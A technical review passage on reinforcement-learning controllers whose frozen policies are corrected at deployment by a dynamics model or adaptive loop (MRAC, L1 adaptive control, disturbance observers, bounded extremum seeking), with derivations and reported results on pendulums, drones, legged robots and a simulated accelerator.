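# Semi-model-dependent reinforcement learning: a model-based correction at deployment, not in training

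## Using a model in training, at deployment, or in both

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers for robots, vehicles and industrial plant, especially when the system's equations are unavailable or too hard to work with. Control theory, an older discipline, usually derives a controller from the equations, often with a proof that the system will stay stable. Much current work combines the two. In semi-model-dependent reinforcement learning, a controller learns without equations, and a model of the system corrects its actions only at deployment. Physics-informed reinforcement learning builds physical laws into the learning. The choice matters for safety because it determines when an error in the model can do harm and how easily an engineer can undo it.

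### Balancing a pole

The field's standard teaching problem is the cart-pole, in which a cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged to it, and a controller pushes the cart to swing the pole up and keep it there. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a worked example. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity at one moment. The action is a fixed push to the left or right, or no push. The policy is the rule that maps the state to an action, now usually with a neural network.

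The designer assigns each state a number, called the reward. In this example, the reward is the product of three factors. The first is 1 when the pole stands upright and 0 when it hangs down, the second falls to 0 as the cart reaches the end of the track, and the third shrinks towards a half as the pole spins faster. The reward is therefore 1 when the pole is upright and motionless in the middle of the track, and 0 when the pole hangs down, even if it is still and centred.

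Reward alone is a poor guide to the next push, because swinging a pole up means first letting it swing the wrong way. The learning algorithm has to judge a state by what follows it, and the value function does that:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

This is the expected total reward from following the policy π from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ is a little below 1. When γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a bit more than a third as much as an immediate one.

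Schoellig and colleagues use the task to train a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action in each state. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random in case another action is better. It needs a great many trials, and its performance can get worse for a while before it improves. It uses no equation of motion and has no built-in guarantee that the cart will stay on the track.

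Newton's laws, together with the masses, the length of the pole and the friction in the hinge, predict the next state from the present state and the push, $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$. Any such f is a dynamics model, whether it is a set of equations or a neural network fitted to recorded motion. The model error is the difference between the motion f predicts and the pole's actual motion. If f is accurate enough, a controller can work without learning. At every step, model predictive control (MPC) searches for the sequence of pushes with the best predicted outcome over the next few steps, applies the first push, and searches again.

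### Four combinations

An engineer can use the model f during training, at deployment, at both stages or at neither. The cart-pole network above does not use f at either stage.

Liu and Wang (2021), in *Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control*, use a model only in training. In this "Dyna-style" approach, the model generates extra practice data to supplement data from the real system, and the finished policy works without the model. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use a model only at deployment, with a simulated running robot. They train the policy without a model, freeze it, and then fit a simple linear model of the joints. An adaptive feedback loop uses this model to correct the motor commands when the friction changes. *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient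 Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a partly physical, partly learned model in both stages. The model generates imagined trajectories for training and helps to plan each action at deployment.

| Model used | System | Job of the model | Where a model error does its damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither phase | Cart-pole network of Schoellig and colleagues | None | Nowhere, but the policy has only its own experience to go on |
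| In training only | Dyna-style learner of Liu and Wang | Generates practice data | In the policy, which keeps the error after the model is gone |
| At deployment only | Running robot of Vernade and colleagues | Defines the joint response that the feedback loop restores | In the action, at every step, until someone repairs or removes the model |
| In both phases | Hybrid planner of *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning* | Generates practice data, then plans | In the policy and in the action |

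The last column concerns safety. A learning algorithm maximises reward in the environment it trains in, including any errors in a model used there. Banerjee, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a biased model can yield a policy that does well inside the model and badly outside it. Removing the error then requires retraining. If the model is used only at deployment, an engineer can refit it or switch it off without changing the underlying policy, but its errors affect the real machine immediately.

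*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a vehicle controller whose command is the sum of two terms, one from a model-based controller and one from a learned policy. The model-based term is present from the first training episode, so the policy learns only to make up for what the model misses. An engineer who later removed that term would be left with a policy that had never controlled the vehicle alone. The system therefore belongs in the bottom row, although its formula is easy to mistake for a policy with a correction added after training.

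### What "semi-model-dependent" means

A controller is semi-model-dependent if its policy π comes out of training without a dynamics model and if, at deployment, the system receives a corrected action

$$a_t = C\big(s_t,\ \pi(s_t),\ \hat f\,\big)$$

where $\hat f$ is a dynamics model and C is the rule for correcting. C may adjust the action of the policy, replace it, or choose which of two controllers acts. In every case C changes the action and leaves the policy alone. The policy is frozen, which means that its parameters no longer change.

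This excludes some closely related methods. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program starts each test episode from the trained parameters and keeps updating both the model and the policy during the episode, so training continues at deployment.

The robot arm in *Planning for Change* (Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker, 2026) is harder to exclude. A frozen policy brings the gripper to a block, and then extremum seeking takes over. This feedback method varies the commands slightly and follows the changes that improve a measured score. The correction happens at deployment but uses no model. *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tests an earlier particle-accelerator controller in simulation. That controller also uses extremum seeking, but it narrowly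 qualifies because its supervisor, which decides at each step which controller acts, uses the beam equations to predict whether the policy's magnet settings would bring the beam too near the pipe wall.

The label "semi-model-dependent reinforcement learning" is not in common use, so readers looking for this literature will do better with related terms. "Inference-time correction" is probably the nearest, though it also covers corrections that use no model. A "safety filter" changes a proposed action only as much as needed to meet stated limits, but engineers also run such filters during training. "Run-time assurance" refers to a monitor and a trusted backup around a controller nobody has fully verified, however that controller was built. "Decision-time planning" means using a model to look ahead before each action, often the same model used in training. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection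 for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) refers to hybrid control, with a "fallback controller" and a "switching supervisor".

Two older terms sound similar to "semi-model-dependent reinforcement learning" but refer to different things. *Integrating a Partial Model into Model Free Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Di Castro and Meir, 2012) uses its "partial model" in learning. *Linear model‐dependent control* (Svoronos, 1987) uses "model-dependent control" to mean a design method for linear systems with one input and one output.

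### A simulator is also a model

Few people train this kind of controller from scratch on real hardware. The accelerator policy learned in a simulator that solves the same beam equations the supervisor uses later. So "trained without a model" can only mean that the learning algorithm never receives the equations. The algorithm submits an action and gets back a state and a reward, just as it would from the real beamline.

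Many researchers accept that reading. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) applies it to simulated flight, where the simulation uses known dynamics but the algorithm receives only samples from them. Vernade and colleagues likewise observe that researchers typically treat the simulator as part of the environment. By contrast, *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) classifies learning from simulated data as model-based.

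This disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it has a practical consequence. If the beam equations were wrong, the error would affect the supervisor directly and the policy through the samples, so the supervisor could approve the very actions it should stop. A model at deployment is an independent check only to the extent that it uses information the simulator did not, such as fresh measurements.

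A rough test is whether the learning algorithm would still run if the real machine replaced the simulator. The algorithm that trains the cart-pole network would. The method in *C-STEP* (2026) would not, because it judges how safe a state is by running many short trajectories from it in a simulator, and nobody can return a real robot to the same state for each new trajectory. *C-STEP* places the method between model-free and model-based learning, which seems right.

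The test fails when the simulator is itself learned. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) uses a learned model to move the vehicle in a driving simulator. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026) trains the policy entirely inside a fixed learned model. Either algorithm could in principle practise on a real machine instead, but it would be unreasonable to say that these policies trained without a dynamics model when they did all their practice in one.

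A model fitted to data to train the policy counts as a model in training, but a ready-made physics simulator does not. This convention is somewhat awkward, since the learning code may be identical in both cases. A replay buffer, the store of past transitions that many algorithms reuse, does not count either because it only plays back what already happened, although Vernade and colleagues point out that it can be read as a crude model of the dynamics.

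### Two senses of "offline"

"Offline" can mean "before deployment" or "from fixed recorded data", and the same text can use both senses. Schoellig and colleagues first use "offline learning" for learning that is typically separate from the controller's operation. Later they use "offline reinforcement learning" for learning from a fixed dataset, with no chance to try anything out.

The accelerator policy gets a different label under each definition. Its training ended before deployment, so it is offline in the broad sense. But the algorithm produced its own data by acting in the simulator, so Schoellig and colleagues would call it "online" reinforcement learning. Banerjee and colleagues keep "online" for algorithms that learn only from data gathered with the latest version of the policy, and they would call this one "off-policy" because it reuses old data.

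"Offline-trained" is a safe term for the broad sense, and "offline reinforcement learning" for the narrow one. Every semi-model-dependent controller is offline-trained, but only some come from offline reinforcement learning. Those carry an extra risk, because an algorithm confined to recordings may settle on actions that the recordings barely cover. An algorithm with a simulator can test such actions during training.

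### Distribution shift

If a heavier pole replaces the one on the cart, a frozen policy keeps applying the pushes that suited the old pole. This difference between training and deployment conditions is called distribution shift, and it can be in the system or in the task.

Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker trained a simulated robot arm on a table with a uniform friction coefficient of 1.0 and a goal that stayed fixed during each episode. The test table had patches with coefficients of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, and in some tests the goal also moved. With a fixed goal, the policy on its own started well, went wrong on the patch with the most friction, and eventually lost contact with the block. It failed almost at once when the goal moved.

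Training a policy under varied conditions does not guarantee that it will perform well when the system changes. The accelerator policy was trained on randomly varied incoming beams, but its reward still fell when two magnets began to oscillate and one of them also drifted out of position.

Retraining needs data from the new conditions, which may have changed again by the time the new policy is ready. Saxena, Williams and colleagues note that even methods built to handle many conditions need such data for any condition outside the set they trained on. Training on randomised conditions covers only the variations that someone thought to include, and it also reduces performance by an amount that Schoellig and colleagues call difficult to predict.

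Using a model at deployment can also help, provided the model describes the changed system well enough. How accurate it must be depends on the case, but experiments on a pendulum on a cart, a system similar to the balanced pole, offer some evidence. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Koryakovskiy and colleagues that compared MPC with reinforcement learning on that system. MPC did better when measurements could determine the model's unknown parameters. When they could not, MPC did better only up to a break-even point in model error, beyond which the learned policy did better.

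## An adaptive feedback loop around a frozen policy

Adaptive control doesn't need a model that predicts the real machine as well as planning does. It dates from the 1960s, when engineers wanted controllers for aircraft and industrial plant that would keep working as conditions changed. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains, the numbers that multiply its measurements to give a command, while the machine runs. In model reference adaptive control (MRAC), an engineer specifies a reference model of how the machine should respond, and the adjustments push the real machine towards that response. The reference model is a target, so it can be useful even if it doesn't match how the machine actually behaves.

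This suits a frozen policy, which already works on the nominal system it trained on. If an inner loop can make the real machine respond as the nominal system would, the policy doesn't have to change.

### MRAC-RL

In *MRAC-RL*, Guha and Annaswamy (2020) apply the idea to a simulated pendulum with a motor at its hinge. A standard learning algorithm trains the policy on a pendulum with nominal mass, length and friction, and the policy then stays fixed. At deployment, a simulation of the nominal pendulum runs alongside the pendulum being controlled.

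1. The policy reads the state $x_r$ of the simulated pendulum and outputs a torque $u_r$ for it.
2. The simulation applies $u_r$ and moves to its next state.
3. The inner loop measures the state $x$ of the real pendulum and computes the tracking error $e = x - x_r$.
4. Using its current gains, the inner loop converts $u_r$ into a different torque $u$ for the real pendulum.
5. It then changes the gains in the direction that reduces the error.

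The inner loop can run faster than the policy, and in some tests it acted ten times for each policy decision.

The policy never receives a measurement from the real pendulum. All its inputs come from the simulated system it trained on, so distribution shift cannot affect it. This also means the policy cannot react to anything that happens to the real pendulum. If somebody grabbed the real pendulum, only the inner loop would respond, while the simulated pendulum would keep swinging and the policy would keep issuing torques for it.

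### The update law and why the error shrinks

A version with one state variable shows the whole mechanism. Let the real system and the reference model be

$$\dot x=\alpha x+\lambda u,\qquad \dot x_r=\alpha_r x_r+u_r,$$

where a dot means rate of change. The engineer knows $\alpha_r$ but not $\alpha$ or $\lambda$, except that $\lambda$ is positive. With full knowledge, the command $u=K^*x+k^*u_r$ would turn the real system into the reference model exactly, provided that

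$$K^*=\frac{\alpha_r-\alpha}{\lambda},\qquad k^*=\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Control engineers call these the matching conditions. The inner loop does not know the ideal gains, so it uses adjustable estimates $\hat K$ and $\hat k$:

$$u=\hat Kx+\hat k\,\xi,\qquad \xi=u_r-(\alpha_r+a)\,e,\qquad a>0.$$

The extra term in $\xi$ pulls $x$ back towards $x_r$. It is necessary because the reference system may be unstable by itself, as an upright pendulum is. Write $\tilde K=\hat K-K^*$ and $\tilde k=\hat k-k^*$ for the errors in the gains. Substituting the command into the two equations of motion gives

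$$\dot e=-a\,e+\lambda\,(\tilde Kx+\tilde k\,\xi).$$

With perfect gains the error would simply decay. The update law deals with the remaining term:

$$\dot{\hat K}=-\gamma\,e\,x,\qquad \dot{\hat k}=-\gamma\,e\,\xi,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. To see why this works, consider

$$U=e^2+\frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\left(\tilde K^2+\tilde k^2\right),\qquad \dot U=-2a\,e^2\le 0.$$

The error equation contributes $2\lambda e(\tilde Kx+\tilde k\xi)$ to the rate of change of $U$, and the update law contributes the same term with a minus sign, so the two cancel whatever the unknown values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are.

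$U$ is a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that is never negative and never rises. The tracking error and the gain errors therefore stay bounded. Since $U$ can't fall below zero, the total squared tracking error over all time is also finite. If the simulated state and command stay bounded too, the tracking error can't keep spiking briefly, so it tends to zero. Guha and Annaswamy (2021), in *Online Policies for Real-Time Control Using MRAC-RL*, prove the same for systems with many state variables and known nonlinear terms, such as the sine in the pendulum's equation.

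The gains need not approach $K^*$ and $k^*$, because that would require commands varied enough to identify every parameter, and the inner loop does not choose the commands. An engineer therefore cannot infer from the final gains what changed in the machine.

### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that the policy behaves well on the nominal system. Like the cart-pole network, a policy trained by model-free reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, and the inner loop does not provide one. The loop makes the real system behave like the simulated one, so if the simulated drone crashes, the real drone will too.

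The uncertainty must also be matched, meaning that the control input can cancel it. On the pendulum, the motor's torque enters the same equation as the effects of mass, length and friction, so the motor can compensate for any of them. A drone's propellers push along its own axis and turn it, but nothing on it pushes sideways, so no command can immediately cancel a side wind. Without matching, $K^*$ and $k^*$ do not exist, and the argument, which depends on them, does not apply.

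The sign of the input gain $\lambda$ matters just as much. If $\lambda$ is negative, as when a motor is wired backwards, the second term of $U$ is negative, and $U$ can decrease indefinitely while the error grows. Each error then changes the gains so that the motor pushes harder in the wrong direction. Saxena and colleagues point out that Nussbaum solved the case of an unknown but constant sign. They use extremum seeking for a sign that changes during operation.

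The argument also assumes continuous adjustment, so it does not directly cover digital controllers, which adjust in steps. Vernade and colleagues explain that stepwise adjustment produces extra terms, and that rigorous proofs for this case typically require small adaptation steps or other changes to the update law.

### Results on a pendulum and a drone

In the pendulum task, the controller must hold the pendulum at a random angle that changes every five seconds. Holding a tilted pendulum takes a steady torque that depends on its mass and length, so a wrong model does more harm here than when balancing the pendulum upright. Guha and Annaswamy trained policies with three algorithms: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient. They tested the policies on 1,000 pendulums whose masses and lengths differed from their nominal values by up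 to 25%, and whose friction ranged from almost none to double the nominal value.

On the nonlinear pendulum, with torque updates 100 times a second, the inner loop cut the average cost from 317 to 220. The same policies averaged about 197 on the nominal pendulum, so the loop removed most of the increase. The mean squared deviation from the simulated angle fell from about 1,300 to 98.

On a linearised pendulum, the deviation from the simulated pendulum fell from 78 to 1.67, but the cost rose slightly, from 134 to 140. The proof covers only the tracking, and close tracking does not ensure a low cost, because a torque that was a good choice for the simulated pendulum may be a poor choice for the real one.

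The drone task is to land on a moving platform, again in simulation. The policy trained with PPO succeeded in 94% of landings on the nominal drone. When Guha and Annaswamy varied the mass, the moments of inertia and the arm length by up to 25%, the policy's success rate fell to 48%. Adding the inner loop raised it to 82% and cut the average time of a successful landing from 7.5 to 3.5 seconds. A policy trained with domain randomisation, which varied these parameters over the same range, reached 74% and took 8.9 seconds on average.

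Another test weakened one propeller. At thrust losses of 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, the policy alone landed 71%, 28%, 4% and 0% of the time. Adding the inner loop raised these rates to 95%, 81%, 47% and 11%. At a loss of 50%, the drone with the inner loop strayed only 4 centimetres on average from the path of an undamaged drone, yet more than half of its landings failed. A landing can fail despite a small average deviation because the landing criteria also limit speed and tilt, and because the average can hide a large error at the end.

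These results are good, but the theorem does not strictly apply to them, because the inner loop used a linear model of the drone near hover, while the simulated drone was nonlinear and the command changed only every 50 milliseconds. A single weak propeller also couples motions that the linear model treats as separate. The evidence for the drone is therefore the landing rate in simulation. There was no hardware test, and the propeller experiment did not include a randomised policy.

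Vernade and colleagues move further from the theorem with Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The policy outputs desired joint angles, and a fixed feedback rule turns them into motor commands. A linear model of the joints, fitted to 200,000 steps of normal running, serves as the reference model. The researchers then halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. The fixed rule helped only a little, while adaptation restored running performance.

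Vernade and colleagues had to depart from textbook MRAC in several ways. No linear model can reproduce the robot's feet hitting the ground, so the gap between the robot and the reference model soon became too large to be informative. They therefore reset the reference model to the robot's real state at every step, and adapted only the velocity gain, with a step size of $10^{-7}$. They acknowledge that the guarantees for linear systems no longer hold after these changes. The method works in their experiment, but the Lyapunov argument no longer justifies trusting it.

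### Estimating one lumped disturbance

L1 adaptive control replaces the running simulation with a short prediction. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adds it to policies that are already trained. The policy receives the real state, and the adaptive loop adds a correction to its command.

Let the nominal system be $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$. The changed system is

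$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\Lambda u+d(t,x)=f(x)+g(x)u+\sigma,\qquad \sigma=g(x)(\Lambda-I)u+d(t,x).$$

$\Lambda$ describes how strongly the actuators respond compared with the nominal system, so $\Lambda=0.6$ means a loss of 40%. The single term $\sigma$ holds everything the nominal model leaves out. A predictor runs the nominal model from the real state and command:

$$\dot{\hat x}=f(x)+g(x)u+\hat\sigma-a(\hat x-x).$$

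Every few milliseconds, the adaptive law turns the prediction error into a new estimate:

$$\hat\sigma=-\frac{a}{e^{aT}-1}\,(\hat x-x).$$

When the sampling interval $T$ is short, the fraction is close to $1/T$, so the estimate is roughly the prediction error divided by the time it took to build up. The controller splits $\hat\sigma$ into a matched part, which the input can cancel, and an unmatched part. It passes the matched part through a low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations, and subtracts the result from the policy's command.

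Unlike the MRAC scheme, this loop does not need a list of the parameters that might change, and it can follow disturbances that vary with time. It still requires that the dynamics be continuous, that the sign of each input's effect be known, and that each input act mainly on its own channel. Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimation error can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking $T$. But the proof assumes that the state and the command stay within fixed limits, so it does not establish that the policy and the correction are stable together.

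Only one of the three systems tested includes a policy trained without a dynamics model. The cart-pole policy came from PILCO, which learns a model during training, and the drone policy came from trajectory optimisation on the physical equations. Both still show what the added loop can do. The loop kept the cart-pole working with a cart six times its nominal mass or a pole a third of its nominal length. It failed in two of ten trials with random masses and lengths, both times after large changes in the pole's mass, which the push on the cart cannot fully cancel. The simulated drone flew close to its ideal path with weakened propellers, or with its mass and inertia multiplied by two to five. The correction helped less in a side wind, as expected from the matching condition.

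The third system is the Pendubot, a two-link arm that has to swing up and balance with a motor only at its first joint. Cheng and colleagues trained two SAC policies in simulation, one on the nominal arm and one with domain randomisation, and ran both on a real arm.

| Change to the real Pendubot | SAC | SAC with L1 | Randomised SAC | Randomised SAC with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Success | Success | Success | Success |
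| Motor effect cut to 50% | Failure | Success | Success | Success |
| 270 g added | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Motor effect cut to 60%, 90 g added | Failure | Success | Success | Success |
| Motor effect cut to 50%, 450 g added | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Rubber band pulling on the joint | Failure | Success | Success | Success |

The randomised policy without L1 did as well as the plain policy with it. But randomising over wider ranges produced worse policies, and in simulation the randomised policy deteriorated badly when the motor effect fell to 30%, while the plain policy with L1 lost only a little. The two methods complement each other, since randomisation can prepare a policy for unmatched changes that L1 cannot cancel. Of the four SAC controllers, only the one that combined both methods succeeded in the hardware test with the heaviest load. The results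 give one success or failure per case, so they do not show how often each controller would succeed.

In the hardware tests on the unmodified arm, Cheng and colleagues had to slow the filter for the randomised policy, because the usual setting made the arm vibrate strongly at the top. This policy already reacted strongly to errors, and adding a fast correction made the combined reaction excessive.

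### When the correction causes the failure

A system small enough to work out by hand shows how a correction can destabilise a good policy. Let the state change by

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t+d,$$

where $d$ is a constant disturbance and the goal is $x=0$. Suppose a policy trained with $b=1$ and $d=0$ is $u_t=-0.5x_t$. On its own it gives $x_{t+1}=(1-0.5b)x_t+d$. This is stable when $1-0.5b$ lies between −1 and 1, so for $0<b<4$, and it settles at $2d/b$. The policy tolerates large errors in $b$ but leaves a permanent offset.

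Now add a correction that assumes $b=1$. It estimates the disturbance from the last step and subtracts it:

$$\hat d_t=x_t-x_{t-1}-u_{t-1},\qquad u_t=-0.5x_t-\hat d_t.$$

When $b$ really is 1, the estimate is exact and the offset disappears. In general, however, $\hat d_t=d+(b-1)u_{t-1}$. The estimate contains part of the controller's own previous command, just as $\sigma$ in the L1 scheme contains $(\Lambda-I)u$. Over time the state is then a mixture of terms that multiply by $z$ at each step, where

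$$z^2-(2-1.5b)\,z+(1-b)=0.$$

Both solutions have magnitude less than 1 only for $0<b<1.6$. Within that range the offset still vanishes even though the model is wrong, but beyond it the correction makes the system unstable.

With $b=2$, $d=0$ and a starting state of 1, the policy alone reaches 0 in one step and stays there. If the correction starts on the second step, once it has an estimate to use, the state runs through 1, 0, 1, −1, 2, −3, 5, −8. These are the Fibonacci numbers with alternating signs, and they grow by a factor of about 1.62 per step. There is no disturbance, but the actuator is twice as strong as in the model, and the correction compensates for the extra effect as if it were a disturbance.

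Filtering also helps here. If the controller subtracts a running average that weights the newest estimate by one quarter and the previous average by three quarters, the stable range widens to about $0<b<2.9$. The controller still removes a constant offset, but more slowly.

| Controller | Stable for | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, $u=-0.5x$ | $0<b<4$ | $2d/b$ |
| Policy with correction | $0<b<1.6$ | 0 |
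| Policy with filtered correction | $0<b<2.9$ (approx.) | 0 |
| Policy optimised inside the nominal model, $u=-x$ | $0<b<2$ | $d/b$ |

The last row shows $u=-x$ for contrast. It is the fastest possible policy in the nominal model because it reaches the goal in a single step, but its stable range is half that of the cautious policy, and it has an offset. A model-free learner rewarded only for speed would find the same policy, so the narrow range comes from tuning for one value of $b$, not from using equations. At $b=2$, however, switching off the correction immediately restores the cautious policy's wider range, while $u=-x$ needs retraining.

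None of the controllers is stable for negative $b$, because of the sign problem again. All of them are stable for positive $b$ below 1. Most of the changes in the experiments above are in this safer range, since they weaken the actuators or make the machine heavier. The exceptions are the 25% variations in the MRAC-RL tests and the lightest carts and poles in the L1 tests. For a drone that has just dropped its parcel, $b$ is above 1, because the propellers have more effect than the model assumes. A real L1 loop samples hundreds of times a second and will have different limits from this example, but a careful test programme would include actuators that are too strong as well as too weak.

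### Whether to train with the loop running

Much of the later work concerns walking robots. *RL2AC*, by Lyu, Lang and colleagues, adds an adaptive controller to a trained policy for a four-legged robot. *RINA*, by Youngquist and Zhang, also keeps adaptation separate from the policy's parameters, and compensates for differences between expected and actual joint torques when a robot carries an unfamiliar load. *Disturbance-Aware Adaptive Compensation in Hybrid Force-Position Locomotion Policy for Legged Robots* (2025) likewise adds torques computed from an estimate of the external disturbance.

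Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, object to adding the loop after training. A policy that practised without it meets a different system once it is switched on. Their own four-legged robot therefore trains and walks with the same disturbance observer, which puts it among the controllers that use a model in both phases. The observer compares the joint motion with a simplified model and estimates a disturbance torque $\hat\tau_d$ that follows the true one, $\tau_d$:

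$$\dot{\hat\tau}_d=L(\tau_d-\hat\tau_d).$$

If the true disturbance never changes faster than a rate $\bar d$, the error eventually stays within $\bar d/L$. Contact forces from footfalls change far too quickly for that, so Han and colleagues handle them separately. They take these forces from the simulator in training and estimate them from joint and motion sensors on the real robot. The robot subtracts the estimated torque at its joints and also feeds the estimate to the policy.

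They compared four controllers in simulation under eleven changes of load, balance and motor strength. With an 11 kg load and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, a standard policy had a velocity error of 0.476 m/s. Subtracting the estimated torque reduced the error to 0.279 m/s, and the full controller, which also gives the policy the estimate, reduced it to 0.194 m/s. HIMLOCO, a policy that infers changed conditions from the robot's own response, had an error of 0.246 m/s. On a real robot, the full controller carried 11.5 kg, almost the robot's own mass, though its policy was trained with at most 3 kg of added load.

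Across the eleven conditions, torque correction alone did worse on average than HIMLOCO. The advantage over HIMLOCO came from letting the policy use the estimate, which it can learn to do only if it has the estimate during training. That is a good argument for training with the observer. But the specific objection to adding an observer after training remains untested, because none of the four controllers was built that way.

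The observer is also slow. Han and colleagues set $L=1$, which, if time is in seconds, means the estimate reaches about 38% of a sudden, steady push after 0.48 seconds. Their simulated sideways push lasted that long, and the robot recovered 64.7% faster than one using the standard policy. Much of that recovery probably came from the trained policy's own reactions rather than the torque correction.

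Drone controllers show a similar split. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes a version of the DATT controller that gives the policy an L1-style estimate as an input during both training and flight. Other designs reverse the roles. In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026), a learned residual policy corrects what a disturbance observer misses.

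*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy during flight instead of freezing it. The drone learns how real flight differs from its simulator, corrects the simulator, and uses it to update the policy. This reduced hovering error by up to 55% compared with DATT and by up to 81% compared with MPC plus L1 adaptation. Neither comparison involves a frozen policy with L1 added afterwards, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost by freezing the policy. Freezing helps with safety because engineers can test the policy on the ground and know that the same policy will fly, though they must still test how the adaptive loop changes its commands.

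## A particle accelerator and a robot arm that hand over to extremum seeking

An adaptive loop like MRAC or L1 works only if the engineer knows which way each input pushes the system. Extremum seeking works without that knowledge, by varying its commands slightly and following whatever improves a measured score. Saxena and colleagues pair it with frozen policies, first on a simulated particle accelerator and later on a simulated robot arm. The policy acts while conditions suit it, and a supervisor switches to extremum seeking when they don't.

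Only the accelerator controller counts as semi-model-dependent, because its supervisor contains beam equations. The robot arm's supervisor just checks whether the gripper has touched the block.

### Bounded extremum seeking

*Extremum Seeking for Linear Time-Varying Systems with Unknown Control Directions* (2024) traces the basic idea of extremum seeking to Leblanc in 1922. For most of its history, engineers used it to fine-tune systems that were already stable. The version relevant here comes from *Extremum seeking with bounded update rates* (Scheinker and Krstić, 2014), which puts the measured score inside a cosine. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the engineer knows the largest possible command in advance, however bad or noisy the score becomes.

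Take a system with one state variable, $\dot x=b\,u$, where $b$ is an unknown constant that may be positive or negative. The controller can measure a cost $J(x)$ but has no formula for it. The control law is

$$u=\sqrt{\alpha\omega}\,\cos\big(\omega t+kJ(x)\big),$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency of the oscillation, $\alpha$ sets its size, and $k$ sets how strongly the cost shifts its timing.

If the cost $J$ were constant, the input would push $x$ back and forth by equal amounts. But the angle inside the cosine advances faster when $J$ is rising than when it is falling, so the uphill part of each cycle is shorter than the downhill part. Over a whole cycle, $x$ therefore moves further downhill than uphill. Reversing the sign of $b$ swaps the two parts of the cycle, but the downhill part still lasts longer.

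Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, give a short proof for one variable. With $b$ added, it goes as follows. Write $\theta=\omega t+kJ(x)$ and subtract the fast wobble from the state:

$$X=x-b\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\omega}}\,\sin\theta.$$

Differentiating gives

$$\dot X=b\sqrt{\alpha\omega}\cos\theta-b\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\omega}}\cos\theta\,\big(\omega+kJ'(x)\,\dot x\big).$$

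The first term cancels against the part containing $\omega$. Substituting $\dot x=b\sqrt{\alpha\omega}\cos\theta$ into the rest leaves

$$\dot X=-k\alpha\,b^2J'(x)\cos^2\theta.$$

At high frequency, $\cos^2\theta$ averages to one half, so the smoothed state follows

$$\dot{\bar x}=-\frac{k\alpha}{2}\,b^2J'(\bar x).$$

This is gradient descent on a cost the controller has no formula for. The unknown gain appears only as $b^2$, so its sign doesn't matter. If $b$ changes with time, the derivation has an extra term proportional to $\dot b\sqrt{\alpha/\omega}$, which is small as long as the oscillation is fast compared with the changes in $b$. With several inputs, each oscillates at its own frequency so that their effects on the cost can be separated.

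The same law can stabilise an unstable system. Scheinker and Scheinker (2016), in *Bounded extremum seeking with discontinuous dithers*, analyse $\dot x=ax+bu$ with $J=x^2$. The averaged equation is $\dot{\bar x}=(a-k\alpha b^2)\,\bar x$, which is stable when $k\alpha>a/b^2$.

### What the averaging result leaves open

*Lie Bracket Approximation of Extremum Seeking Systems* (Dürr, Stanković and colleagues, 2011) gives the averaging argument a general form using Lie brackets, which describe the net movement left over when a system alternates between two motions. Scheinker and Scheinker extend the result for the bounded version to signals with jumps, such as the square waves that digital hardware produces easily. They prove that for any time span and tolerance, there is a frequency $\omega^*$ above which the real state stays within that tolerance of the averaged one over that time span.

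The theorem doesn't give a value for $\omega^*$, and a digital controller limits how high the frequency can go, because each oscillation needs several control steps. Leon and colleagues use ten steps for the fastest oscillation. Raising the frequency with $\alpha$ fixed also requires larger commands. When $b=1$, the leftover wobble has size $\sqrt{\alpha/\omega}$ and the command has size $\sqrt{\alpha\omega}$. In one simulation by Scheinker and Scheinker, with $\alpha=1$ and $\omega=100$, the wobble was 0.1 and the command reached 10. With the same $\alpha$, shrinking the wobble to 0.01 would take commands of 100.

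Measurement noise that doesn't depend on the state drops out of the averaged equation, provided that it isn't concentrated near the frequency of the oscillation.

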